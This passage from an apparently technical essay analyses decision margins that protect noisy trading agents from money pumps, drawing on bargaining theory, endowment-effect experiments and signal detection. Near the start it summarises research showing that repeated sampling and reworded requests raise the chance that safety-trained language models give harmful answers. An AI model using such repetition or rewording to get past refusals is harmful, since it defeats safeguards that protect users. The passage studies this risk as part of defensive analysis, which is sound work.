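If the noise and the number of offers are both unlimited, no margin stops cycles. A larger margin only delays them, though the delay grows very quickly. At five standard deviations, the same program would need about 40 days for each accepted trade.

The trader again does best with things of equal value. When F is log-concave, 1/F is convex, so the averaging argument works in reverse and the total wait is shortest when every step is equally hard. With three things of equal value, the trader in the running example would need about 10 offers per round instead of 19 when there is no margin, and 45 instead of 174 when the margin is $2. A trader who knows the agent's true values can do as well with unequal things by charging $1 more for each of the two improvements and $2 less for the swap of C for A, so that the agent faces the same net loss at every step.

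Repetition makes a language model more likely to give a rare harmful answer at least once, just as it makes an agent more likely to make a rare bad trade. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

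They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If this applies to trades, a trader could try different wordings of an offer and keep using the one the agent accepts most often, so the waits would be shorter than those given above.

An agent can limit repetition directly by treating a refusal as final until something relevant changes. It can also store its first valuation of each item and reuse it. This rules out cycles because the error in each valuation then stays the same from one choice to the next.

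### The trader's best fee

How much the agent loses while the trader waits depends on the fee. Since a higher fee also makes acceptance rarer, there is a best one for the trader to charge. For things of equal worth, the trader earns on average

f × F(−(m + f)/s)

per offer. The true gains are zero, so this is also the agent's average loss. If the trader raises the fee slightly, it gains the increase on every trade the agent still accepts, but loses the whole fee on trades the agent now refuses. These effects balance when

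f = (chance of an error above m + f) / (density of the noise at m + f)

The equation has no neat solution for normal noise but is easy to solve numerically.

| Margin | Best fee, normal noise | Offers per accepted trade | Loss per offer, normal noise | Loss per offer, logistic noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 s | 4.4 | 0.17 s | 0.15 s |
| 1 s | 0.51 s | 15 | 0.033 s | 0.031 s |
| 2 s | 0.37 s | 112 | 0.0033 s | 0.0053 s |
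| 3 s | 0.28 s | 1,940 | 0.00015 s | 0.00088 s |

With s at $2, the trader's best fee against an agent with no margin is about $1.50, and the agent loses 34 cents per offer. A $2 margin reduces this loss to 6.7 cents, a $4 margin to 0.7 cents and a $6 margin to 0.03 cents. The losses with no margin and with a $2 margin are two to four times what the trader in the running example took with unequal things and a fixed $1 fee. These figures assume the trader knows both s and m. A trader that has to learn them from the agent's refusals will earn less.

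A margin can also make the pump unprofitable while leaving it possible. If each offer costs the trader one cent in computing or staff time, the trader breaks even when the agent's margin is about 1.8 standard deviations, or $3.70. If the margin is any wider, the trader loses money on average, even with the most profitable fee.

How the margin affects the trader's best fee depends on the tail of the noise, which is the distribution of very large errors. With normal noise, the best fee falls as the margin widens. With logistic noise, it levels off at about 0.55 s, because the chance of an error above a given size shrinks by nearly the same proportion with each extra dollar. With fat tails, it rises. For example, if the chance of an error above some large amount is inversely proportional to the cube of that amount, the best fee is half the margin, and doubling the margin cuts the agent's loss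 per offer only to a quarter.

Economists have found the same pattern in ordinary markets. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) studies n sellers of the same product. Each buyer has a random liking for each seller, and sellers set their prices before knowing these likings. When there are many rivals, a seller wins only the buyers who happen to like it unusually strongly, much as a trader facing a margin sells only when the agent makes an unusually large error.

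When the number of sellers, n, is large, the mark-up that Gabaix and colleagues derive is proportional to the ratio in the equation above, evaluated at the error that only one draw in n exceeds. Going from 10 sellers to 1,000 only about halves the mark-up with normal noise, but cuts it to a hundredth of its original size with uniform noise, where every error up to a limit is equally likely. As sellers are added, the mark-up levels off with Gumbel noise, whose upper tail resembles the logistic one, and rises with fat-tailed Pareto noise.

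### A margin for a given number of offers

Since a margin only sets the wait, an agent must decide how long is long enough. One way is to limit the chance that it accepts any of N worthless offers, meaning trades with no true gain. If it accepts each with probability p, the chance of refusing all N is (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the chance of any mistake to at most 1%, this must be at least 0.99, so p can be at most about 0.01/N. That is one in 100,000 for a thousand offers and one in 100 million for a million.

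The approximation works only while the overall chance is small. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day and answers each harmfully with probability one in a million. Multiplying the two gives an average of one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

The table shows the margin that keeps the risk of any worthless trade at 1% for four kinds of noise with the same standard deviation. The fee is negligible, which is the safe assumption because the trader can choose the fee. In the first row, the error on each option is uniform between −b and b, so the 2b rule applies, and 2b is about 2.45 s. The last row uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail follows the inverse-cube rule.

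| Noise | One offer | 1,000 offers | 1,000,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform error on each option | 2.1 s | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Normal | 2.3 s | 4.3 s | 5.6 s |
| Logistic | 2.5 s | 6.3 s | 10.2 s |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 2.6 s | 28 s | 276 s |

The shape of the noise hardly affects the margin required for one offer, but it changes the margin required for a million offers by a factor of more than a hundred.

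They also grow at different rates. With normal noise, a margin of s × √(2 ln 50N) is always enough, and going from a thousand offers to a million adds only 1.3 standard deviations to it. Gabaix and colleagues use a similar formula for the largest of n normal draws. In their example, buyers' liking for each toothpaste has a standard deviation of $1, and even with a million producers the average buyer gains at most $5.25 from the variety.

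With logistic noise, the margin is about 0.55 s × ln(100N), so every tenfold increase in offers adds 1.3 standard deviations to the margin. With fat-tailed noise, a thousandfold increase in offers multiplies the margin by ten.

An agent may care more about its total loss than about avoiding every worthless trade, because one such trade at a tiny fee costs almost nothing. With normal noise and s at $2, a margin of about $8.70 keeps the expected loss over a million offers to $1, even if the trader charges the most profitable fee. Keeping the chance of any worthless trade over those offers to 1% takes a margin of about $11.20. With either margin, the agent would also reject many good trades.

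### Why the tail matters more than the spread

The standard deviation, s, mostly reflects ordinary errors, which a wide margin blocks. Only the very largest errors get through, and two kinds of noise with the same standard deviation can produce very different numbers of them. Over a million offers, an agent with logistic noise and an s of $1 needs a margin of $10.15, while an agent with normal noise needs only $10.10 even with an s of $1.80. If the errors on each option are uniform, a $9.80 margin blocks every worthless trade over any number of offers, even with an s of $4.

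If the agent knows only s about the noise, it has to allow for the worst possible distribution. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of an error at least k standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + k²). To guarantee a risk of at most 1%, the agent would need a margin of about 10 standard deviations for one offer, 315 for a thousand and nearly 10,000 for a million. Such margins would block almost all trade, so any usable margin depends on some assumption about the tail of the noise.

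An agent can easily mistake logistic noise for normal noise, and the mistake makes worthless trades much more likely. For the same s, the two give acceptance rates that never differ by more than 2.3 percentage points, so a few hundred ordinary choices are rarely enough to tell them apart. At a margin of 4.3 standard deviations, though, an agent accepts one worthless trade in 100,000 offers if its noise is normal and one in about 2,300 if its noise is logistic. An agent that sets this margin for a thousand offers, believing that its noise is normal, has a 35% risk of making at least one worthless trade, instead of 1%, if the noise is really logistic. With a million offers and a margin of 5.6 standard deviations, the same mistake leads to about 38 worthless trades.

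A good fit to everyday choices is therefore weak evidence about the tail. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) fits a logistic choice model to hotel bookings by 28 language models, which is a sensible way to estimate how they weigh price against quality. But the language models ran at temperature zero, which removes the randomness of sampling. The logistic error mainly represents influences that the choice model leaves out, so it is not evidence that noise drawn anew for each choice has a logistic tail.

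Work on rare failures of language models suggests that estimating the tail directly is better. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict how dangerous the worst request among tens of thousands would be. For each request, they measured the probability that the model would give a particular harmful output. They then compared two forecasts. One fitted a normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of all the transformed probabilities. The other used only the ten highest and extended the straight line that extreme values tend to follow on a suitable scale.

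The forecast based on the tail was wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, and the one based on the mean and spread was wrong by 2.4. The tail forecast underestimated the danger 34% of the time, and the other did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues measured differences between requests, whereas a trader who repeats one offer exploits differences between answers to the same request. Extrapolating from the tail is probably more accurate in that case too, but it still made large errors, so an agent that relies on such a forecast should widen its margin.

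Testing a margin directly takes many trials. If an agent refuses a worthless trade in all n trials, we can be 95% confident only that its acceptance rate is below about 3/n. A thousand offers require an acceptance rate of no more than one in 100,000, and confirming that takes about 300,000 consecutive refusals. For a million offers, it takes about 300 million.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by altering its internal activity so that it gives them more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. A developer could try the same with a model altered to accept trades too readily. But for a margin meant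 to last a million offers, the method would have to work for probabilities 10,000 times smaller than that.

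## How many beneficial trades does a margin give up?

With normal noise and s at $2, a margin of $11.20 keeps the risk of making any worthless trade in a million offers to 1%. With that margin, the agent gives up about 3% of its possible gains if its good trades are worth an average of $40 after the fee, and about 97% if they are worth an average of $2. Both percentages assume the exponential distribution of gains described below. Figures without a named source are calculated.

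### Lost trades and lost value

Call a trade beneficial if its true gain exceeds the fee, and write g for the difference, d − f. An agent without noise accepts when g is greater than m, so it refuses the beneficial trades with the smallest gains and keeps the rest. If h(g) is the density of gains among the beneficial trades on offer, and μ is their average gain, then

share of trades lost = ∫₀ᵐ h(g) dg
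share of value lost = (1/μ) × ∫₀ᵐ g h(g) dg

When the margin is small, the density hardly changes between zero and m, so the share of trades lost is about h(0) × m. The gains the agent refuses are spread roughly evenly over that range and average about m/2, so the share of value lost is about h(0) × m²/(2μ). Doubling a small margin therefore doubles the number of trades lost but quadruples the value lost. The first few cents of margin cost very little because the trades they block would have gained at most a few cents each.

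For a worked example, suppose gains follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are the most common and larger ones become rarer at a steady rate. The formulas become

share of trades lost = 1 − e^(−m/μ)
share of value lost = 1 − (1 + m/μ) × e^(−m/μ)

With an average gain of $1, they give the following losses.

| Margin | Trades lost | Value lost | Average gain refused |
|---|---|---|---|
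| $0.25 | 22% | 3% | $0.12 |
| $0.50 | 39% | 9% | $0.23 |
| $1 | 63% | 26% | $0.42 |
| $2 | 86% | 59% | $0.69 |

When the average gain is $1, an agent with a 50-cent margin turns down two in five good trades but keeps 91% of the value. With a $2 margin, it loses most of the value as well as most of the trades. These shares depend only on the ratio of the margin to the average gain, so a $20 margin with an average gain of $10 gives the same shares as a $2 margin with an average gain of $1.

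A $1 margin blocks the same trades as a $1 rise in the fee, but the agent doesn't have to pay the margin. It therefore keeps 74% of the original value with the margin and only 37% with the higher fee.

### Good trades that noise turns away

A noisy agent refuses some good trades even without a margin, because it sometimes underrates them. With a margin, it accepts a trade worth exactly m after the fee half the time. It refuses a trade worth one standard deviation more than that 16% of the time, if the noise is normal. To get the total losses, we multiply the density of gains by the chance of refusal:

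share of trades lost = ∫₀^∞ h(g) × [1 − F((g − m)/s)] dg

The formula for the share of value lost has an extra factor of g in the integrand and divides the integral by μ, as before. The next table assumes normal noise and the same exponentially distributed gains, with a mean of $1.

| Margin | Trades lost, s = $0.50 | Value lost, s = $0.50 | Trades lost, s = $1 | Value lost, s = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
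| $0 | 15% | 4% | 24% | 10% |
| $0.25 | 25% | 7% | 31% | 14% |
| $0.50 | 37% | 13% | 38% | 19% |
| $1 | 59% | 27% | 54% | 30% |

At a $1 margin, the noisier agent gives up fewer beneficial trades than an agent without noise (54% against 63%) but more value (30% against 26%). This is because it overrates some small gains and accepts them, while underrating some large ones and rejecting them.

The rule that a small margin gives up almost no value also no longer holds when choices are noisy. When s is $1, the beneficial trades that look barely acceptable to an agent with no margin are actually worth 53 cents on average. The first cent of margin blocks these trades, so the value lost grows in proportion to m from the start. With a 25-cent margin, this agent loses about 4% of the value in addition to what it already loses to noise, compared with 3% for the noiseless agent. The relative difference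 is larger for smaller margins. These figures leave out the harmful trades that the margin also blocks, so deciding whether the margin is worthwhile takes a separate calculation.

### A margin that comes from bargaining

People can also behave as if they had a margin even when their choices aren't noisy and they don't fear money pumps. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a sale in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price without knowing what the object is worth to the other. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the object is sold at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps it.

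Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both have a reason to shade their offers. By asking for slightly more, the seller raises the sale price by half the increase, but risks losing the sale if the buyer's offer falls just short. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, give the equilibrium, in which each side's rule is the best reply to the other's:

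seller's price = ⅔ × seller's value + $25
buyer's price = ⅔ × buyer's value + $8.33

We can check the seller's rule directly. Under the buyer's rule, offers lie evenly between $8.33 and $75. For a seller with value v who asks a, the benefit of asking a dollar more is half a dollar times the chance that the offer exceeds a, which is proportional to 75 − a. The cost is the gain on a sale that just fails, a − v, times the chance of just failing. The two balance when

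½ × (75 − a) = a − v

which gives a = ⅔v + 25. A seller with a value of $40 therefore asks $51.67. A buyer with a value of $60 offers $48.33, and they don't trade, although a sale would have created $20 of value. If the buyer's value is $70, the offer is $55 and the object sells for $53.33.

Setting the two prices equal shows that a sale takes place only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Let x be the difference between their values as a fraction of the $100 range. Among beneficial trades, x has density 2(1 − x), so a cutoff of m eliminates 2m − m² of the trades and 3m² − 2m³ of the gains. When m is one quarter, 56% of the beneficial trades and 84% of the gains remain. This cutoff comes from strategic bidding, but the losses from a decision margin are calculated the same way.

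No other voluntary bargaining procedure does better in this case. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that if either person can walk away and no outsider adds money, the gap between the two values must average at least $50 in the trades that go through. The average gap over all beneficial trades is only $33, so some trades with small gaps have to fail. Dropping every trade with a gap below a cutoff raises the average with the least loss, and a cutoff of $25 brings it to $50. For every beneficial trade to go through, an outsider would have to contribute at least $16.67 per pair of traders, which equals the average gain per pair from those trades.

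The losses depend heavily on whether small gains are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe a seller whose value is either $1 or $4 and a buyer whose value is either $0 or $3. A fixed price of $2 then captures every beneficial trade, because the only beneficial pairing gives each side $1. Either side could hold a margin of just under $1 without losing any of these trades. At the other extreme, *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) considers the worst distributions of values. It cites a recent proof by Liu, Qin, Ren and Wang that the best feasible procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains when the two values are independent.

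Decision margins on the two sides of a trade add up. If the buyer and seller each want to gain at least $12.50, they can agree on a price only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. If only one of them requires this margin, the pair loses 4% of the possible gains from trade, and if both do, it loses 16%. An agent that chooses its margin based only on its own losses ignores the gains the other side loses when the agent refuses a trade.

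Real negotiations also often fail when a trade would benefit both sides. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2024) examined 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products. They could not observe how much buyers and sellers valued the items, so they used the offers to estimate bounds on those values. For example, a buyer who offers $150 for a phone presumably values it at $150 or more. For one popular phone, 27.6% of negotiations ended in a sale, but they estimate that the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8%. At least 46% of the beneficial trades therefore failed. For the median product the figure was at least 37%, and across products it ranged from 18% to 54%.

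The 44% of trades lost in the sealed-price game falls inside that range, though the eBay buyers and sellers took turns making offers and their values were not uniformly distributed. The eBay percentages count deals, so the share of value lost was probably smaller if deals with small gains were the most likely to fail. By the same measure, fewer deals failed when sellers had set prices at which eBay would automatically accept or decline an offer. Sellers who use that feature may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that a fixed rule helps.

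### The mug markets

The best-known measurement of a shortfall in trade comes from classroom markets. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990), every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University received a coffee mug that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore. Owners marked the prices they would sell at, the other students marked the prices they would buy at, and the experimenters worked out the price at which supply matched demand.

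The researchers handed out the mugs at random, so about half should have gone to students who valued them less than the typical student did. If owning a mug doesn't change how much a person values it, about half of the mugs, or 11 out of 22, should then be sold. The researchers ran the market four times, then picked one round at random and carried out only that round's trades. They did the same with boxed pens. Before these markets, the students had traded tokens that the researchers would redeem for a stated sum, which differed from student to student.

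| Goods | Markets | Trades expected | Trades observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| Mugs | 4 | 44 | 9 |
| Pens | 4 | 44 | 18 |

The token markets served as a control, since token trades should also have fallen short if students had misunderstood the forms, found trading a nuisance or bluffed out of habit. Across four experiments, token markets reached 91% of the expected volume, compared with 31% for markets in ordinary goods. The shortfall in ordinary goods did not shrink as the markets were repeated. In the first experiment, the median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay $2.25 to $2.75.

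A trading margin would produce this fall in volume, but ordinary choice noise would not. If owners and buyers made the same kind of errors, the errors would spread out both sets of valuations equally, and about half of the mugs would still change hands, though some would go to the wrong people.

Most of the reluctance to trade came from the sellers. In a later experiment, Kahneman and colleagues added a third group, the choosers, who had no mug and chose between receiving a mug and receiving money. Choosers and sellers faced the same outcomes, since both would leave with either a mug or money. But the median seller wanted $7.12 for a mug, while the median chooser valued one at $3.12 and the median buyer offered $2.87. When they repeated the experiment with price tags left on the mugs, the figures were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers, so buyers in that version were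 noticeably reluctant too.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Knetsch in which students could swap one item for another, as in a money pump. In a class given mugs, 89% of students kept them when offered a chocolate bar instead. In a class given chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug. In a third class with a free choice, 56% took the mug. If the classes had similar tastes, about 79% of students would have kept whichever item they were given. Nobody could pump those students by swapping mugs and chocolate back and forth, but many of them ended up with the item they would not have chosen.

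The value lost in the mug markets is harder to estimate than the number of trades lost. If the possible gains were spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and the trades with the smallest gains failed, the share of value lost would be the square of the share of trades lost. Losing 80% of the trades would then mean losing 64% of the value. This is a rough figure, but it shows that the loss of value can still be large when a margin blocks most trades.

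Whether students actually lost that value is disputed. Kahneman and colleagues argue that owning something changes how much a person wants it. They call this the endowment effect and attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If a student who has just received a mug values it at $7, refusing $5 for it is not a mistake, and there are fewer beneficial trades to make. The refusal is a real loss only if owning the mug doesn't change the student's underlying utility function. This model assumes that ownership doesn't change it for an agent with a decision margin, so a shortfall in trades like the one in the mug markets would be a real loss for that agent.

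### How well the mug results have held up

The main challenge came from Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, who suspected that students misunderstood how their stated prices would affect what they got. When they gave participants extensive training and practice with the pricing procedure before asking about mugs, the gap between buying and selling prices disappeared. Plott and Zeiler (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay*, conclude that researchers can make the gap for ordinary goods appear or disappear by changing such procedures.

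Later results are mixed. *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* reports new data in which the gap again disappeared for mugs under these procedures but persisted for lotteries. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, followed the same approach and found a gap for mugs, even among people who had never made a plainly inferior choice in the paid practice rounds. This result counts against misunderstanding as the main cause.

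Evidence from outside the classroom also suggests a shortfall in trading, though a smaller one than in the mug markets. *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) used a representative household survey in Germany. Interviewers gave each respondent either a towel or a notebook with a pen, both worth about €5, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. If ownership made no difference, half should have accepted, but only 32% of about 2,800 respondents did. The rate was 38% for people given the towel and 28% for those given the notebook, which implies that roughly a third of people would have kept whichever item they were given.

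Telling respondents about the swap in advance made no difference. Fehr and Kübler also found suggestive evidence that people swapped more often just before payday than just after it, so the reluctance may weaken when money is short. People who swapped were more likely to own shares and to have moved house a year later. This suggests the reluctance is partly a lasting trait and affects larger decisions than choosing between a towel and a notebook.

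The cause of the shortfall is less settled than the shortfall itself. Fehr and Kübler found no link between a person's willingness to swap and a separate measure of loss aversion. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults about lotteries. They also found a gap between buying and selling prices, but it had little relation to loss aversion, and the two prices were at best weakly correlated. If everyone had the same fixed margin, the prices would be correlated, because people who valued a lottery more would both pay more and ask more. But if each person adds a personal margin when selling and subtracts it when buying, the correlation falls to zero when margins vary as much across people as values do. Noise in the stated prices would also weaken the correlation.

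Strategic bidding could also explain the reluctance to trade. Lunn and Lunn found that people who valued the object less than others did set proportionally higher selling prices, and people who valued it more set proportionally lower buying prices. Sellers and buyers in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium do the same. A seller with a value of $0 asks $25 more than that, and one with a value of $60 asks only $5 more. A buyer with a value of $100 bids $25 below it, and one with a value of $40 bids only $5 below. Lunn and Lunn suggest that people set prices as if they expected to meet a series of trading partners, as they usually do outside the laboratory. The reluctance would then be a sensible habit that people carry into experiments where it doesn't benefit them. However, a general bargaining habit should also have reduced trade in tokens, and it did so only slightly.

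### When the loss is worse than it looks

The average gain can be a misleading guide to how much value a margin gives up. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 offers that are each worth 40 cents after the fee, and one that is worth $100. The average gain is about 50 cents. If the agent assumed that gains were exponentially distributed and set a 50-cent margin, it would expect to lose 26% of the value. It would actually lose $400 out of $500, or 80%, because it would reject every 40-cent offer. Businesses that make many small sales have the same problem, as do people who improve a portfolio through small adjustments.

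Combining small trades can help. A package of ten 40-cent trades is worth $4. If the errors on the trades are independent, the package's standard deviation is about 3.2 times that of a single trade. Scaling the 50-cent margin to match gives $1.58, so the package would usually pass. This works less well if the agent makes the same error on each trade, because the errors then add up instead of partly canceling out.

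Refusing a trade can also make an agent miss later trades that depend on it. Suppose two trades, with exponentially distributed gains averaging $1 each, have to happen before someone offers the agent a third trade worth $20, and each opportunity comes only once. An agent without noise but with a 25-cent margin accepts both early trades 61% of the time, so it misses the $20 trade 39% of the time, even though its margin would not have blocked that trade. It loses 37% of the total value. We would put the loss at 0.2% if we assumed that all three trades would be offered anyway.

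An agent that foresees the third trade can count its value towards the gain from the first, and will then rarely refuse the first. The myopic agents in this model can't do that, so a margin harms them most when early steps bring small gains and later steps large ones, as when someone trades up from a cheap item to a valuable one or takes a poorly paid job to qualify for a better one.

An agent also loses more if it gets only one chance at each trade. With a $2 margin and s at $2, it accepts a trade worth $2 after the fee half the time. If the offer is repeated with fresh noise each time, the agent accepts by the third attempt 88% of the time, so its loss is mostly a delay. Treating every refusal as final protects the agent against a trader who repeats a bad offer, but the agent then permanently loses half of these beneficial trades.

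## When is a positive margin worth its cost?

A margin blocks good trades as well as bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if the trades it blocks would have lost money overall. Widening it by a cent affects only the trades that looked just good enough to pass. The extra cent helps if those trades lose money on average, but if they make money, the margin is already too wide. At the best margin, trades that look barely acceptable break even on average.

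To find that point, the agent needs to know something about the offers it gets. Two simple assumptions about these offers give exact answers. Both cases use normal noise, drawn anew for each offer.

### Offers scattered around an average

Suppose the true gain after the fee, d − f, is normally distributed across offers, with mean M and variance w². M is zero if the average offer breaks even after the fee, and negative if it loses. The agent sees only x, the apparent gain after the fee.

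An agent that knows M, w and s can combine x with M, giving x more weight when its errors are small and M more weight when they are large:

expected true gain after the fee = (w²x + s²M) / (w² + s²)

The trade is worth accepting when this is positive. The denominator always is, so the condition is w²x + s²M > 0, or

x > −M × s²/w²

The right-hand side is the best margin. If offers are fair on average, it is zero however noisy the agent is, because an offer that seems to break even is equally likely to be better or worse than it looks. If offers are bad on average, the best margin is positive and grows with the square of the noise. If offers are good on average, it is negative, and the agent should accept some trades that look like small losses.

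The table shows the average result per offer when s and w are both $2.

| Average offer (M) | Best margin | Result with no margin | Result with best margin | Result with $2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$2 | $2 | −$0.04 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| −$1 | $1 | $0.17 | $0.20 | $0.18 |
| $0 | $0 | $0.56 | $0.56 | $0.44 |
| $1 | −$1 | $1.17 | $1.20 | $0.89 |

A $2 margin turns a small loss into a small profit in the worst of these markets, but costs the agent 28 cents per offer in the best one. The agent does reasonably well without any margin until offers become quite bad.

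A fee alone can make offers bad on average. If the things on offer are as likely to be better than the agent's holding as worse, M is −f and the best margin is f × s²/w². With a $1 fee and s and w both at $2, the best margin is $1. If the things hardly differ in value, w is close to zero and the best margin is very large. No swap can then be worth the fee, so the agent should refuse them all.

### Good offers mixed with worthless ones

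Offers may also come in distinct kinds. Say a share q of them are worthless and lose the agent f, while the rest gain it g after the fee. The agent must judge from a noisy impression which kind it faces. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s as signal detection theory. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone who hears what may be footsteps on a foggy night and must judge whether anyone is there.

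The best rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be with a signal than without one. The observer should answer yes when

likelihood ratio ≥ (chance of no signal / chance of a signal) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For the trading agent, a good offer is the signal. A false alarm costs f and a miss costs g, so the right-hand side is qf/((1 − q)g). Apparent gains are centred on g for good offers and on −f for worthless ones, with standard deviation s in both cases. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore

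((x + f)² − (x − g)²) / (2s²) = (f + g)(2x + f − g) / (2s²)

Setting this equal to the logarithm of the right-hand side and solving for x gives the best margin:

m = (g − f)/2 + (s²/(f + g)) × ln(qf / ((1 − q)g))

The first term is the midpoint between the two kinds of offer. The second raises the margin when worthless offers are common or costly. When f, g and s are all $1, the midpoint is zero and only q matters.

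| Share of worthless offers | Best margin | Good offers accepted | Worthless offers accepted | Result per offer, no margin | Result per offer, best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | 84% | 16% | $0.34 | $0.34 |
| 90% | $1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | −$0.059 | $0.030 |
| 99% | $2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | −$0.149 | $0.0005 |

When 99% of offers are worthless, an agent with no margin loses $149 over a thousand offers, and an agent with the best margin earns about 49 cents, only slightly more than if it refused to trade at all. More noise has a similar effect. With 90% worthless offers, doubling s to $2 raises the best margin to $4.39 and cuts the average result from 3 cents to about a tenth of a cent.

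A positive margin can also be right when offers are good on average. If half of them lose $1 and half gain $10, with s still at $1, the average offer gains $4.50, yet the best margin is $4.29. No offer truly gains $3, so one that appears to is probably a losing trade that the agent has overrated. The margin saves 8 cents per offer. It blocks almost no good trades because, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's two-value example, small gains are impossible.

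The rule takes a different form if the noise has heavier tails than the normal distribution. With logistic noise and f, g and s at $1, no apparent gain is more than about 38 times as likely to come from a good offer as from a worthless one. If worthless offers outnumber good ones by 99 to 1, the agent should refuse every offer, however attractive it looks. With the fat-tailed Student's t noise used earlier and 90% worthless offers, the agent should accept only apparent gains between 59 cents and $3.41. It should refuse offers that look better than that because an enormous error is nearly as likely with a worthless offer as with a good one. An agent using a plain margin would accept these offers, since a plain margin has no upper limit.

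People find such criteria hard to set. Landy mentions airport baggage screeners, who have reason to demand strong evidence because bombs are rare, but also reason to act on weak evidence because missing one could do great harm. He cites evidence that people choose the criterion badly when the odds are far from even. A trading agent most needs the right margin under those same conditions, so a person's sense of what is cautious enough is a poor guide to setting it.

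### Counterparties who know more than the agent

In both cases so far, the offers an agent gets don't depend on what the other side knows. But a better-informed counterparty will mainly propose trades that are bad for the agent. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that this alone can explain why stock dealers sell at one price, the ask, and buy at a lower one, the bid. In their model, the gap remains even though the dealer has no costs and competition holds the expected profit on every trade to zero.

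In their worked example, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or $11. Take the case where the two are equally likely, so that it is worth $6 on average. A fraction α of customers are insiders who know which it is. The others trade for reasons of their own, such as needing cash, and half of them buy and half sell whatever the price. If the dealer sets an ask of A, it breaks even when

α × ½ × (11 − A) = (1 − α) × ½ × (A − 6)

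The left side is the expected loss to insiders, who buy only when the share is worth $11. The right side is the expected profit from everyone else who buys. The solution is A = 6 + 5α, and the same reasoning gives a bid of 6 − 5α. With 20% insiders, the dealer sells at $7 and buys at $5.

The dealer's estimate of $6 is correct on average, but selling at $6 would lose $1 per sale, because when someone wants to buy, the chance that the share is worth $11 rises from 50% to 60% and its expected value rises to $7. A trading agent is in the same position if the people making offers know its holdings better than it does. M is then negative for the trades they propose, even if prices are fair across all the trades they could have proposed. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the ask rises and the bid falls when insiders become more numerous or better informed, or when other customers become more sensitive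 to price.

A dealer benefits more from a spread than an agent does from a decision margin. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older account of market making in which a wider spread reduces the dealer's losses to informed customers and raises its earnings from other customers. An agent that only answers other people's offers has no such earnings to offset the good trades it turns away.

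The dealer also revises its prices as it learns. If a customer buys at $7, the next bid is $6 and the next ask is about $7.92. With enough trading, prices come to reflect what the insiders know and the spread shrinks towards zero. But trading can stop if high prices put off ordinary customers, a case Glosten and Milgrom also consider. Suppose each ordinary customer is willing to pay somewhere between nothing and twice the share's expected value, the share has a 10% chance of being worth the higher value, and 30% of customers are insiders. Then the dealer cannot sell at any price without expecting a loss.

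Customers who want to buy get no offer, so the dealer has no purchases to learn from. The problem persists until the insiders leave or the information comes out some other way. A very wide margin can trap an agent similarly, because without trades it gets no results that would show that offers have improved.

### Sellers who control the noise

The formulas also treat s as a property of the agent, but sometimes the seller can choose it. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who buy a lottery if one previous buyer had a good experience with it. This rule is unreliable because one result is weak evidence of a lottery's average payoff, and a seller can design a lottery to exploit this.

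For example, suppose a lottery is equally likely to lose the buyer $10 or bring a tiny gain. Half of the people who consider it will see someone who gained, and they will buy. Each buyer loses $5 on average, so the seller earns $2.50 per person who considers buying. No other chance of winning earns the seller more, as long as buyers can't lose more than $10.

Now suppose people buy only if the person they observe gained more than a margin m. The seller has to offer a larger prize and make it rarer. If the chance of winning is r, the seller earns

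r × ((1 − r) × 10 − r × m)

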